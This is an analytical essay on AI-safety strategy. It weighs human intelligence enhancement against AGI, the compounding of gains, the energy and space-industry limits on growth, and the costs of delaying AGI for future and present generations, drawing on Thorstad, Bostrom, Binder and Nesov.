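### Whether it would still be human self-improvement

An unedited emulation has a fairly good claim to be human. It would have the person's memories and habits of thought, and running it faster would affect how soon it reached its conclusions more than the conclusions themselves. It might also need a good imitation of the person's body, because hormones constantly affect mood and motivation, and people learn to move in bodies of a particular size and weight. But people who lose limbs or receive artificial ears remain themselves, so a rough substitute might be enough.

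Speeding up or copying an emulation has limits, however. A million copies of one philosopher would share the same blind spots, and extra time might help them no more than it would help the sped-up dog mind that Vinge imagined. Overcoming these limits would require editing the emulation itself, and the more the improvement came from editing, the weaker the claim that a human had improved.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives two reasons to fear that an emulation's values would drift. The structures beneath the cortex, which strongly influence what people want, are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model accurately. Researchers would also fill gaps in the model with whatever made it work, whereas a child's character develops through an ordinary upbringing. An emulation could therefore end up with human intelligence but motives that no human has had,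 without anyone intending it.

Unlike biological enhancement, emulation would let its makers keep an unedited copy of the person to question each new version. They could undo a change if the copy disliked the answers. But the copy could be fooled, and if each approved version replaced it, a long series of small changes could still lead to a mind that the original person would have rejected. Someone would also have to decide whether it was acceptable to switch off the versions that failed, since each might be as much a person as the one who agreed to the scan.

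## Whether gains in human intelligence would compound

Smarter people might find better ways to make people smarter. If every generation did this for the next, a modest first gain could grow into a very large one, much as I. J. Good expected of machines that design better machines. The outcome depends on whether each gain is larger or smaller than the one before.

### The loop as a series

Suppose that the first round of enhancement adds *g* SDs to people's intelligence, and that every later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. After *n* rounds, the total gain is

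*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + ... + *gr*^(*n* − 1) = *g*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

or simply *ng* if *r* is exactly 1. If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink and their total never passes *g*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

The table assumes that the first round adds 1 SD and that each round takes 25 years, roughly the time a child takes to grow up and start doing research. The values of *r* are illustrative. Nobody has measured *r*, because nobody has completed a round.

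| Time | Total gain if *r* = 0.7 | If *r* = 1 | If *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1 SD | 1 SD | 1 SD |
| 50 years | 1.7 SD | 2 SD | 2.3 SD |
| 100 years | 2.5 SD | 4 SD | 6.2 SD |
| 200 years | 3.1 SD | 8 SD | 23.9 SD |
| Eventual total | 3.3 SD | No limit | No limit |

A large first gain can make up for a low *r*. If the first round added the 3.3 SDs in Benson-Tilsen's worked example and *r* were 0.7, three rounds would add 3.3 + 2.3 + 1.6, or 7.2 SDs, which is enough to reach his target without an explosion.

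Repeated selection can produce steady gains even if the researchers never become smarter. Illinois breeders raised the oil content of maize this way for about 100 generations. Repeated embryo selection in a laboratory would be similar, because the embryos would not contribute to the research. Enhancement would speed up later gains only if enhanced people improved the methods.

Whether they would improve them fast enough depends on two quantities. If each generation of researchers gets *a* times as much done as the last, while the next gain is *d* times as hard to achieve, then

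*r* = *a* / *d*

This assumes that twice as much research produces twice the gain, which is optimistic. The number of enhanced people also matters. If 10,000 of them each did the work of ten ordinary researchers, they would add only about 1 per cent to the world's research, which employs the equivalent of about 9 million full-time researchers. If they all joined a field of 10,000 researchers, they would multiply its work by 11.

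### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new medicines approved in the United States for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research. In the 2000s, they got less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

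His main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. But the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the same rate of growth took 18 times as much research. Over a 25-year round, that pace gives

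*d* = 18^(25/43) ≈ 5.4

If enhancement became harder as fast as chip-making did, each generation would have to do more than five times as much research as the last just to keep *r* at 1.

The comparison may be too harsh, because each doubling adds more transistors than all earlier doublings combined, whereas an *r* of 1 requires only another step of the same size in SDs. Nobody knows whether another SD of intelligence is more like another doubling or another fixed batch of transistors.

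Some of the tools for enhancement have also become much cheaper. *Below the Surface* (2026) reports that the Human Genome Project cost about $2.7 billion, while sequencing a genome to research standard now costs less than $500. But cheaper sequencing has not made enhancement easy, because polygenic scores still explain only a small part of the variation in IQ.

Economists disagree about how to interpret the general decline. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists three objections: ideas may be getting easier to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or inventions may have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. An invention is disruptive if it leads later inventors to stop building on what came before. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) describes a study of 2.9 million American patents from 1977 to 2005, which found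 that the average patent had become less disruptive. Less disruptive inventions would still be a problem for the loop, because a generation that produced only small refinements would probably not achieve large gains in intelligence.

New researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge and found that inventors were starting later, specialising more and working in larger teams. In later work, he found that the average age at which people made great discoveries and inventions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Another such rise would lengthen a 25-year round to about 31 years. Enhancement could help, since abler people learn faster and can hold more in mind. But it would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries. Thorstad regards their depletion as a feature of the problem, whoever is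 working on it.

### How far Thorstad's critique applies to people

Thorstad is arguing against the idea that AI will improve itself until it is many times more intelligent than any human. Besides the difficulty of finding new ideas, he gives four reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18.
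2. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a task and cannot speed up the rest, the task becomes at most ten times faster.
3. Growth runs into physical limits, as chip makers found when transistors approached the size of atoms and became hard to cool.
4. Exponential growth in computing power has usually produced only linear improvement in performance, for example in chess, Go and weather forecasting.

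He also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The world's population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Similarly, a value of *r* above 1 in the first two rounds would be poor evidence that it would still be above 1 in the tenth.

The bottleneck argument is even stronger for people than for machines. If a round of enhancement takes 25 years and 20 of them are childhood, even instant research would shorten the round by only a fifth. The size of the skull also physically limits the size of the brain.

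However, falling research productivity does not by itself show that *r* is below 1. Chip makers kept Moore's law going for more than 40 years by increasing their research as fast as the problem became harder. In the loop, each gain in intelligence supplies some of that increase, so the outcome depends on whether *a* exceeds *d*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for ideas getting harder to find and still forecasts that AI will greatly speed up progress. It conservatively estimates that a hundredfold increase in research effort over a year would be equivalent to speeding up research about thirtyfold. But this estimate covers only thinking, and research also needs physical experiments.

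The argument from linear performance depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. A chess player with an Elo rating 400 above an opponent's should score ten times as many points as the opponent, and one rated 800 above should score 100 times as many. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning against a given opponent. Similarly, if each extra standard deviation of IQ multiplied what a researcher could discover, equal steps in IQ would produce ever larger steps in capability.

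The people Benson-Tilsen wants would also be much less extraordinary than the machines Thorstad considers. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A few rounds of combining existing genetic variants might qualify, but a loop that ran for centuries would not.

### What exceptional people achieve

*r* is high only if extra ability greatly increases what a person can discover. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a similar claim about machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's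 contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer.

Better evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It has followed thousands of Americans who did exceptionally well on university entrance tests before they were 13. In 2013, Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 320 participants in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, at least 3.7 SDs above average. By the age of 38, 44 per cent had doctorates, compared with about 2 per cent of Americans. The study also found that, within the top 1 per cent, participants in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn doctorates in science, publish research and obtain patents.

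Extra ability therefore seems to keep helping well beyond the level that a scientific career requires. But *a* cannot be calculated from these numbers. People compete for doctorates, professorships and patents, and if everyone became abler, the number of professorships would not rise in proportion. Many of the participants also had educated parents and took special courses, which may explain some of their success. And a doctorate is a qualification rather than a measure of research output. As a rough guide, 44 per cent is 22 times 2 per cent, which over about four SDs is a factor of a little over two per SD. If research output followed the same pattern, *a* would be well below the 5.4 that the comparison with chips requires. But output is much more unequal than qualifications, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

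The study provides no evidence about people at +6 SD. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey of enhancement methods guesses that at about that level people would become able to find a better way of describing what happens in their own minds, practise until they could follow their thoughts almost without effort, and use what they noticed to improve the description. Eventually, in the commenter's view, they could apply the method to itself. If this worked, they would improve within months, without waiting for a new generation.

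The commenter knows of nobody who has done it and says the guess is based on a very few great thinkers, such as Einstein. About eight people above +6 SD in intelligence should be alive now, and none has visibly done it, though nobody knows who they are.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that people can improve their own thinking and that greater ability helps, but he expects a much weaker effect. One person still has a skull of fixed size, one thread of attention and one pair of hands. Reprogramming oneself is hard, and so is passing the results on to anyone else. He sees no reason for a special threshold near +6 SD, and another commenter points out that it would be a strange coincidence if one lay just at the edge of present human ability. These are good reasons to want many very able people rather than rely on one.

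The same commenter expects the opposite pattern from biological treatments. A treatment that added two or three SDs to an average adult might add only 0.2 or 0.3 SDs to someone already at +6 SDs. Benson-Tilsen also expects diminishing returns, but far less steep ones.

### Culture as a second loop

People also become more capable by improving the tools and methods they share. Writing let them keep more knowledge than anyone could remember, printing spread it, and science gave them better ways of finding mistakes. Each helped people invent the next, and an adult can learn a new method in weeks.

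Intel's engineers use computers to design better chips, which go into the computers they use to design the next chips. The writer Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, takes this example from the software engineer Ramez Naam and argues that it is already a form of self-improvement by something more intelligent than any individual. Intel has grown enormously this way, but its growth slowed as it became larger. Factories, energy and customers all have to keep up, and the company depends on the rest of the economy for most of what it needs.

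The history of the whole economy supports compounding more strongly. Growth was extremely slow for most of human history and sped up greatly after the Industrial Revolution, so the cultural loop has at times behaved as if *r* were above 1. Vinding accepts that growth has accelerated before but thinks recent trends give reason to doubt that it will explode. He also argues that the great difference between humans and chimpanzees came mostly from humans beginning to accumulate knowledge, which can happen only once.

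Culture seems to have raised intelligence test scores as well. Scores rose by nearly half a standard deviation every 25 years, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but its recent halt in several rich countries suggests that steady cultural gains can end without warning.

The simplest way to strengthen this loop is to add researchers. About one person in 900 is now a researcher. If one in 100 were, there would be nine times as many. But if research became harder as fast as it did for chips, the extra people would sustain the present rate of progress for only about 33 years.

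Adding researchers also has drawbacks. *Below the Surface* notes that in some fields the number of researchers has grown much faster than funding, so they spend more effort competing for it, and that additional funding has diminishing returns. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* adds that specialisation makes it harder to combine ideas from different fields, and that research has become slower and more risk-averse. Better institutions could reduce some of these problems without adding researchers.

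The supply of people is limited too, since demographers expect the world's population to stop growing this century. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents one of a family of economic models in which policy can raise living standards but cannot permanently raise the growth rate. In the standard versions, lasting growth requires ever more researchers. Enhancement would be another way to increase research effort, by making each researcher more productive.

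In a discussion prompted by a 2021 online debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, one participant wrote that the limits on accumulating human knowledge "seem mostly biological". People learn less easily as they age, they need sleep, they cannot copy themselves, and they die, so each has time to master only a small part of what others know. Yudkowsky called the comment "a pretty good Eliezer model", meaning that it captured his own view fairly well.

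If that is right, healthier and longer working lives could speed up culture as much as higher intelligence could. But someone at +7 SD would still sleep, age and start life knowing nothing, so most of these limits would still apply. People have also done more to get round biology than the argument implies. Libraries preserve writers' knowledge after their deaths, and thousands of specialists can build an aircraft that none of them fully understands.

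### The length of a round

AI developers do not have to wait for a child to grow up. Christiano suggested in the same debate that AI might one day double the speed of AI research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. Taken literally, the remaining intervals add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months

so an endless series of doublings would fit into a year. Chip supplies and slow experiments would prevent that, but rounds of AI development can at least get shorter. A biological round cannot become much shorter than a childhood, so even if human gains grew by 30 per cent each time, they would still arrive a generation apart. Emulations could escape this limit, because nobody would have to raise them from birth.

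AI could therefore pull ahead even if its gains compounded poorly. Suppose that each round of AI development took a year and had an *r* of only 0.9. In 25 years, the total improvement would be

(1 − 0.9^25) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 9.3

times the first gain, while enhanced humans would have completed a single round.

A ban on AGI would remove the race, but the bans under discussion would last only decades. Fifty years allows at most two human rounds, and fewer if the technology takes 15 to 30 years to develop, as Millidge expects. After two rounds, the total gain in the table is 1.7 SDs if *r* is 0.7 and 2.3 SDs if *r* is 1.3. Doubling the first gain would add far more than that difference. If enhanced people are to solve the alignment problem during a ban, the size of the first gain matters much more than whether later gains compound.

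## When humans could command far more energy and matter

Gains in intelligence may or may not compound, but energy use has compounded for two centuries. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give figures that amount to about 0.7 terawatts (TW) of continuous power in 1800 and just over 20 TW in 2022. If energy use grows by a fraction *a* each year, the time it takes to rise from *P*₀ to *P* is

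*t* = ln(*P* / *P*₀) / ln(1 + *a*) years

The American physicist Tom Murphy popularised this calculation in 2011, assuming that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or about tenfold every century. The table shows the formula's results from a starting point of 20 TW, including for slower and faster growth.

| Growth in energy use | Until waste heat warms Earth by 6 °C | Until use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | Until use equals the Sun's whole output |
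|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 630 years | 910 years | 3,070 years |
| 2.3% a year | 275 years | 400 years | 1,350 years |
| 30% a year | 24 years | 35 years | 117 years |
| Doubling every year | 9 years | 13 years | 44 years |

These dates depend very little on the exact starting figure and heavily on the growth rate, which changes over time. In 1969, when human energy use was growing at about 5 per cent a year, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko expected the heat from it to rival sunlight in less than 200 years. Growth has since slowed to around 2 per cent a year.

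### Heat on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today this waste heat averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. The waste heat is negligible now, but it would grow as fast as energy use, even if people stopped burning coal and oil.

A planet loses heat by radiating it, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. From this, Balbi and Lingam derive a simple estimate of the warming. With their figures for Earth, it is

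Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where *Q* is the waste heat and 238 is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, both in watts per square metre, and 288 kelvin is Earth's average temperature. Six degrees of warming, which some ecological models suggest could make biodiversity collapse, would take about 10,000 TW, or 520 times present use. At 42 degrees, Earth could start losing its water to space. That would take about 88,000 TW, half the sunlight that reaches the planet. Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth of 1 per cent a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industry. They think the formula probably underestimates the warming, since it leaves out changes in the atmosphere.

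More efficient machines would not help for long. If engineers cut waste heat to a tenth, growth at 2.3 per cent a year would cancel the gain in a century. Solar panels add less heat than reactors do, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, and only the light that Earth would have reflected adds heat. Even so, by the same formula, covering the planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 degrees.

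Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a species whose energy use grows like this. It can make its planet uninhabitable, stop growing, or move its industry into space. A factory in space still produces heat, but it does not warm the planet where people live. Moving off Earth would also give access to sunlight that misses the planet and to material in asteroids and other planets. The Sun's total output and the speed of light would still be limits, and getting there would be a new problem.

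### Getting industry into space

Companies have begun to plan data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's H100 chips. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. It has said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts a tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity each year.

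Rockets now lift only a few thousand tonnes a year, so that plan requires a several-hundredfold increase. SpaceX charges a few thousand dollars a kilogram, and at $3,000 the million tonnes would cost $3 trillion to launch. Google researchers estimated in 2025 that launching a data centre into orbit would cost about as much as powering one on the ground if launch prices fell to about $200 a kilogram. They thought prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s, which would reduce the cost of launching the million tonnes to $200 billion.

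Physics allows much lower launch prices. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least 33 million joules, or about 9 kilowatt-hours, which is roughly a dollar's worth of electricity. Cooling is hard in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. A flat radiator at room temperature sheds about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need a radiator of more than a square kilometre, which is large but not impossible.

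Launching everything from Earth would still be far too slow for the growth in the table. If 100 gigawatts of capacity were added each year, orbital power would take 200 years to match what the world uses now. Anyone who wanted a large part of the Sun's output would have to build the collectors from material already in space.

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun. Its mass, spread over a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit, would supply about 1.2 kilograms for each square metre, enough for a sheet of aluminium nearly half a millimetre thick. Overcoming Mercury's gravity would take about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. Supplying that energy would take almost 3 billion years at the world's present 20 TW, but the Sun gives off as much in 80 minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore suggested using the first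 collectors to power the mining for the next ones. They estimated that robots could finish in about 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four. Their estimate assumes robots that can mine, refine and build without human help, and no such robots exist yet.

### How fast machines could build more machines

The case for reaching these limits within decades depends on machines replacing human workers. Suppose, as a rough picture of the American economy, that it takes three dollars' worth of buildings and equipment to produce a dollar's worth of goods a year. If 15 cents of that dollar replace whatever has worn out and another 7 cents add new equipment, the economy grows by

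0.07 / 3 = 2.3 per cent a year

If people consumed nothing and put the other 85 cents into new equipment, it could grow by

0.85 / 3 = 28 per cent a year

Nobody does this, partly because people want to consume what they make and partly because the new factories would have no workers. Factories that could make their own workers would remove the second reason.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, does a much more detailed version of this calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American government tables for 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they own, and applied John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together. He found that with robots doing the work, output would double about once a year. Allowing for construction time, it would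 still double in well under two years, and in about two years without fossil fuels. This growth is faster than 28 per cent a year because an economy devoted to growth would make machine tools and power stations instead of houses and restaurant meals.

Binder assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do human work at a competitive price. He thinks such AI could also run robots, which would be cheap. A $30,000 robot working nonstop in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as he expects, his estimate of the growth rate would hardly change.

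Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few robots and not many of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. He replies to several objections:

- Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would not slow growth much.
- If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.
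- Companies might take years to adopt the technology, but that would delay the growth and not prevent it.
- An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

History gives his estimate some support. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year, but they did it by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy. In China, the best example of a whole country, electricity generation grew about sevenfold between 2000 and 2024. That is a doubling roughly every eight years, even though the country invested around 40 per cent of its output and had hundreds of millions of rural workers to draw on. Machines that copied themselves might do much better, but a calculation alone is weak evidence that they could cut the doubling time from eight years to one.

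The tables also omit some causes of delay. They list the concrete and copper a power station needs, but not the time its owners spend waiting for permits or in disputes with neighbours. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth, but he expects competition between countries to weaken that regulation, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than one that did not. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with him, gives roughly annual doubling even with heavy regulation.

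*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end. If AI matched human researchers and then kept improving on anything like current trends, it would supply far more than that. The essay argues that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. It predicts that robots will then double industrial output every few years or even months, and eventually perhaps in weeks or days, as some living things do. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three stages of this change: AI directing human workers, robots that reproduce without people, and machines that assemble products atom by atom.

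Doublings that fast would run into energy limits. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 Forethought essay, objects that it may seriously underestimate how long a solar-powered factory must take to copy itself. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an industry that ran on them could not double every few weeks until engineers made panels that took far less energy to manufacture. Heat would also limit growth, because if energy use grew with output, nine weekly doublings on Earth would take it past the level that warms the planet by 6 degrees. Weekly doubling could therefore last only a couple of months before industry had to move into space.

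None of this needs more than human intelligence. Binder's robots only have to be as capable as the workers they replace, and many jobs in mining, building and manufacturing may need much less than full human intelligence. People without AGI might therefore grow their economy much faster than they do now. But going from 20 TW to all the sunlight reaching Earth would be an 8,700-fold increase in energy use. Raising output by the same factor with a fixed human workforce would mean automating all but one in every 8,700 hours of work. Growth on that scale would depend on automating the last few jobs, which are the most likely to need something close to AGI.

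### The race for off-world resources

If industry can double every year, a short lead in time becomes a large lead in production. A country that started two years before an equal rival would have four times the rival's production. If both then expanded into space at the same rate, the first would hold four-fifths of the Sun's output once all of it was claimed. It could do this without fighting anyone or taking anything that others owned.

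*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to the growth of Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and remains powerful partly because of the land it took. The essay recommends that countries agree on rules before the race begins. If seizing resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more willing to intervene while they still could. Present law is unclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but since 2015 American law has let companies own what they mine there.

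Far more energy and matter lie beyond the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light, but only about 116 million at 50 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a figure of 10 billion. The number is limited because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for any probe to reach them.

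Launching the probes would take surprisingly little energy for anyone who already controlled a star. The energy of a probe of mass *m* is

*E* = (*γ* − 1)*mc*²

where *γ* is 7.1 at 99 per cent of the speed of light. For one kilogram, that is 5.5 × 10^17 joules, or everything the world uses in nearly eight hours. Ten billion such probes, one for each galaxy, would need 14 seconds of the Sun's output. Stopping costs more. Even with a perfect rocket that turned its fuel entirely into light, a probe would have to weigh about 14 times as much at launch to be able to stop, though on the longest journeys the expansion of the universe would do some of the braking. Armstrong and Sandberg's title comes from their own, more cautious estimate of six hours of sunlight.

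Getting enough energy is therefore easier than building the probe. Nobody knows how to make a one-kilogram probe that could survive hitting dust at nearly the speed of light and then build a civilisation from whatever it found. At that speed, the journey would take about a decade to the nearest ten star systems and up to 30 billion years to most of the galaxies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the first arrivals might keep what they took, because a star system seems easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first launches could determine who owned most of the reachable universe long before anyone arrived.

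### What a thousand-year wait would cost

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues from the same figures that there is no hurry. If people built AGI soon, it might give them a tiny share of these resources within ten years, but they might get far more if they waited, perhaps for 1,000 years, until they knew how to build it safely. On this view, most arguments about how fast to develop AGI focus on the wrong timescale.

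The cost of the wait in lost galaxies is easy to estimate. The most distant point that a light-speed probe launched today could ever reach is now about 17 billion light-years away. Each year of delay brings that boundary one light-year closer. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the fraction lost each year is

3 / 17,000,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

Waiting a thousand years would mean losing about 700 of the 4 billion galaxies, or one in 5.7 million. The stars would also burn some of their fuel in the meantime, but 1,000 years is one ten-millionth of the lifetime of a star like the Sun.

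Seven hundred galaxies contain something like 70 trillion stars, and someone who cares about every life that could exist may not consider that a small loss. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the local group of galaxy clusters loses more than 10^14 potential human lives. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed. Settlers could use the galaxies for billions of years, so lowering the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that reasoning, Nesov's 1,000-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by even one in a million.

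Rival civilisations do not change the result much. Suppose the nearest one is a billion light-years away and both sides expand at close to the speed of light. If humanity started 1,000 years later, the border would be about 500 light-years closer to Earth, out of a distance of 500 million light-years. Nesov adds that both sides would probably have invented everything worth inventing long before they met, so neither would have better technology.

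Other disasters are a much greater concern. If humanity had a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each century, through war or engineered disease for example, its chance of doing so within 1,000 years would be almost 10 per cent. The expected loss would be about half a million times the loss from cosmic expansion. Nesov replies that nearly all such dangers are man-made, and that a world able to stop everyone from building AGI for 1,000 years could probably control them too.

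Nesov is partly right, since both tasks require governments to cooperate for a long time and watch for rule-breakers. But success at one would be weaker evidence about the other than Nesov suggests. A ban on AI could rely on advanced chips coming from a few factories and running in large, conspicuous buildings, whereas someone making a dangerous virus might need only a small laboratory. Governments have prevented nuclear war since 1945 but have failed to stop many other weapons from spreading.

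A ban would also have to be extremely reliable. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the yearly chance were one in 100, it would almost certainly fail within that time. Yudkowsky and Soares guess on If Anyone Builds It that holding humanity at its present level for ever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", which would severely restrict the freedom to grow that the plan is meant to preserve.

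The world would also change during the wait. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, the heat it released would exceed the 6-degree limit in less than 300 years, so people would have to move industry into space or stop increasing their energy use. If they moved industry and energy use kept growing at the same rate, then after 1,000 years, even without AGI, they would be using about one part in 2,500 of the Sun's output, or more than 800,000 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth.

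Nesov's argument is therefore strong as a claim about how much the distant future would lose by waiting, but weak as a plan. It doesn't depend on waiting the full 1,000 years. A 50-year delay would put only about 35 galaxies out of reach, so concern for the distant future gives anyone who accepts his reasoning almost no reason to oppose a shorter delay. The serious objection concerns people who are alive now.

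### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future generations aside and asks when people now living should want superintelligence. He assumes that they have on average another 40 years to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, their risk of death might stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which would give them a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it immediately had a probability *x* of killing everyone, people would on average live longer by launching than by never launching as long as

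(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below 97 per cent. This is where life expectancy breaks even, not a risk that Bostrom says people should accept. It also depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same sum would put the break-even risk at 33 per cent.

The choice between launching now and never launching is unrealistic, so he then considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. In his model, people die at a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Suppose the risk from AI is 20 per cent and a year's research would cut it to 18 per cent. The chance of success would rise from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative gain of 2.5 per cent. But 2.5 per cent of people would have died in the meantime, so waiting would no longer be worthwhile. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years at most. It is longest when research makes steady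 but fairly slow progress, because very fast progress soon makes AI safe enough and very slow progress makes waiting pointless.

The model's constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the population and less than a third of the model's rate. Most people alive today are fairly young, so most of their deaths are decades away. With the real rate, waiting in the example would remain worthwhile until the risk fell below 10 per cent.

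More elaborate versions of the model divide the wait into two parts. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once it exists, but before anyone deploys it widely, they can test it directly and may make very rapid progress for some months. Bostrom therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes that whoever has AGI can keep it contained and is willing to pause despite competitors. He warns that a badly designed pause might drive research into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

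Bostrom also argues that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young can wait for a safer one. Many people care less about extra years in the distant future than about the next few. Few, for example, would toss a coin for a doubled lifespan if losing meant immediate death. Taking this preference into account lengthens the best delay.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the forum discussion of the paper expects people to quote the surgery comparison and the slogan and forget the qualifications. A reply there, apparently from Bostrom, says that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may be part of one. The paper reaches a different answer from *Astronomical Waste*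 mainly because the two count different people, so it does not overturn that earlier work.

Nesov doubts that people who argue for haste to save those now alive take their own argument seriously. He says they could promote cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future technology will revive them, but almost nobody takes it up. Most people who reject cryonics probably think it will not work, though, and they can still want very much to live. One commenter under his essay doubts that a restored brain would continue the same person's experience, and that anyone would keep the freezers running through a period of upheaval.

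Progress in ordinary medicine would ease the conflict. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that slowed age-related decline by 90 per cent and became available within five years, without superintelligence. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of death as they now face in less than ten. Research on ageing may therefore do more than a gain in intelligence to make a long delay acceptable to the people who would live through it.

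## Whether a small share of resources means disempowerment

A thousand-year delay is worthwhile only if ending up with only a tiny share of the reachable universe would be a serious loss. But a tiny share could still be enormous. The table shows how much each person would get if 8 billion people divided shares of different sizes equally, assuming that each of the 4 billion reachable galaxies has 100 billion stars as bright as the Sun.

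| Humanity's share | What it amounts to | For each person |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 billion galaxies | 50 billion stars |
| 1 per cent | 40 million galaxies | 500 million stars |
| One part in a billion | 4 galaxies | 50 stars |
| 2.5 × 10^-21 | One star | 4.8 × 10^16 watts |
| 5 × 10^-36 | The power that human bodies use | 100 watts |

If humanity had just one star, each person would have 2,400 times as much power as the whole world uses now, or more than 10^15 times what a brain uses. Each person's share could run about 48 billion emulated minds at a megawatt each.

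### Welfare, influence and growth

Disempowerment could mean losing welfare, influence over events or the chance to grow, and people could lose one of these without losing the others.

People's welfare depends on how much they have, not on their share of the total. Keeping everyone's body running takes about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in 10^15 of one star's output, so people who shared a star's output would go hungry only if it were distributed extremely badly.

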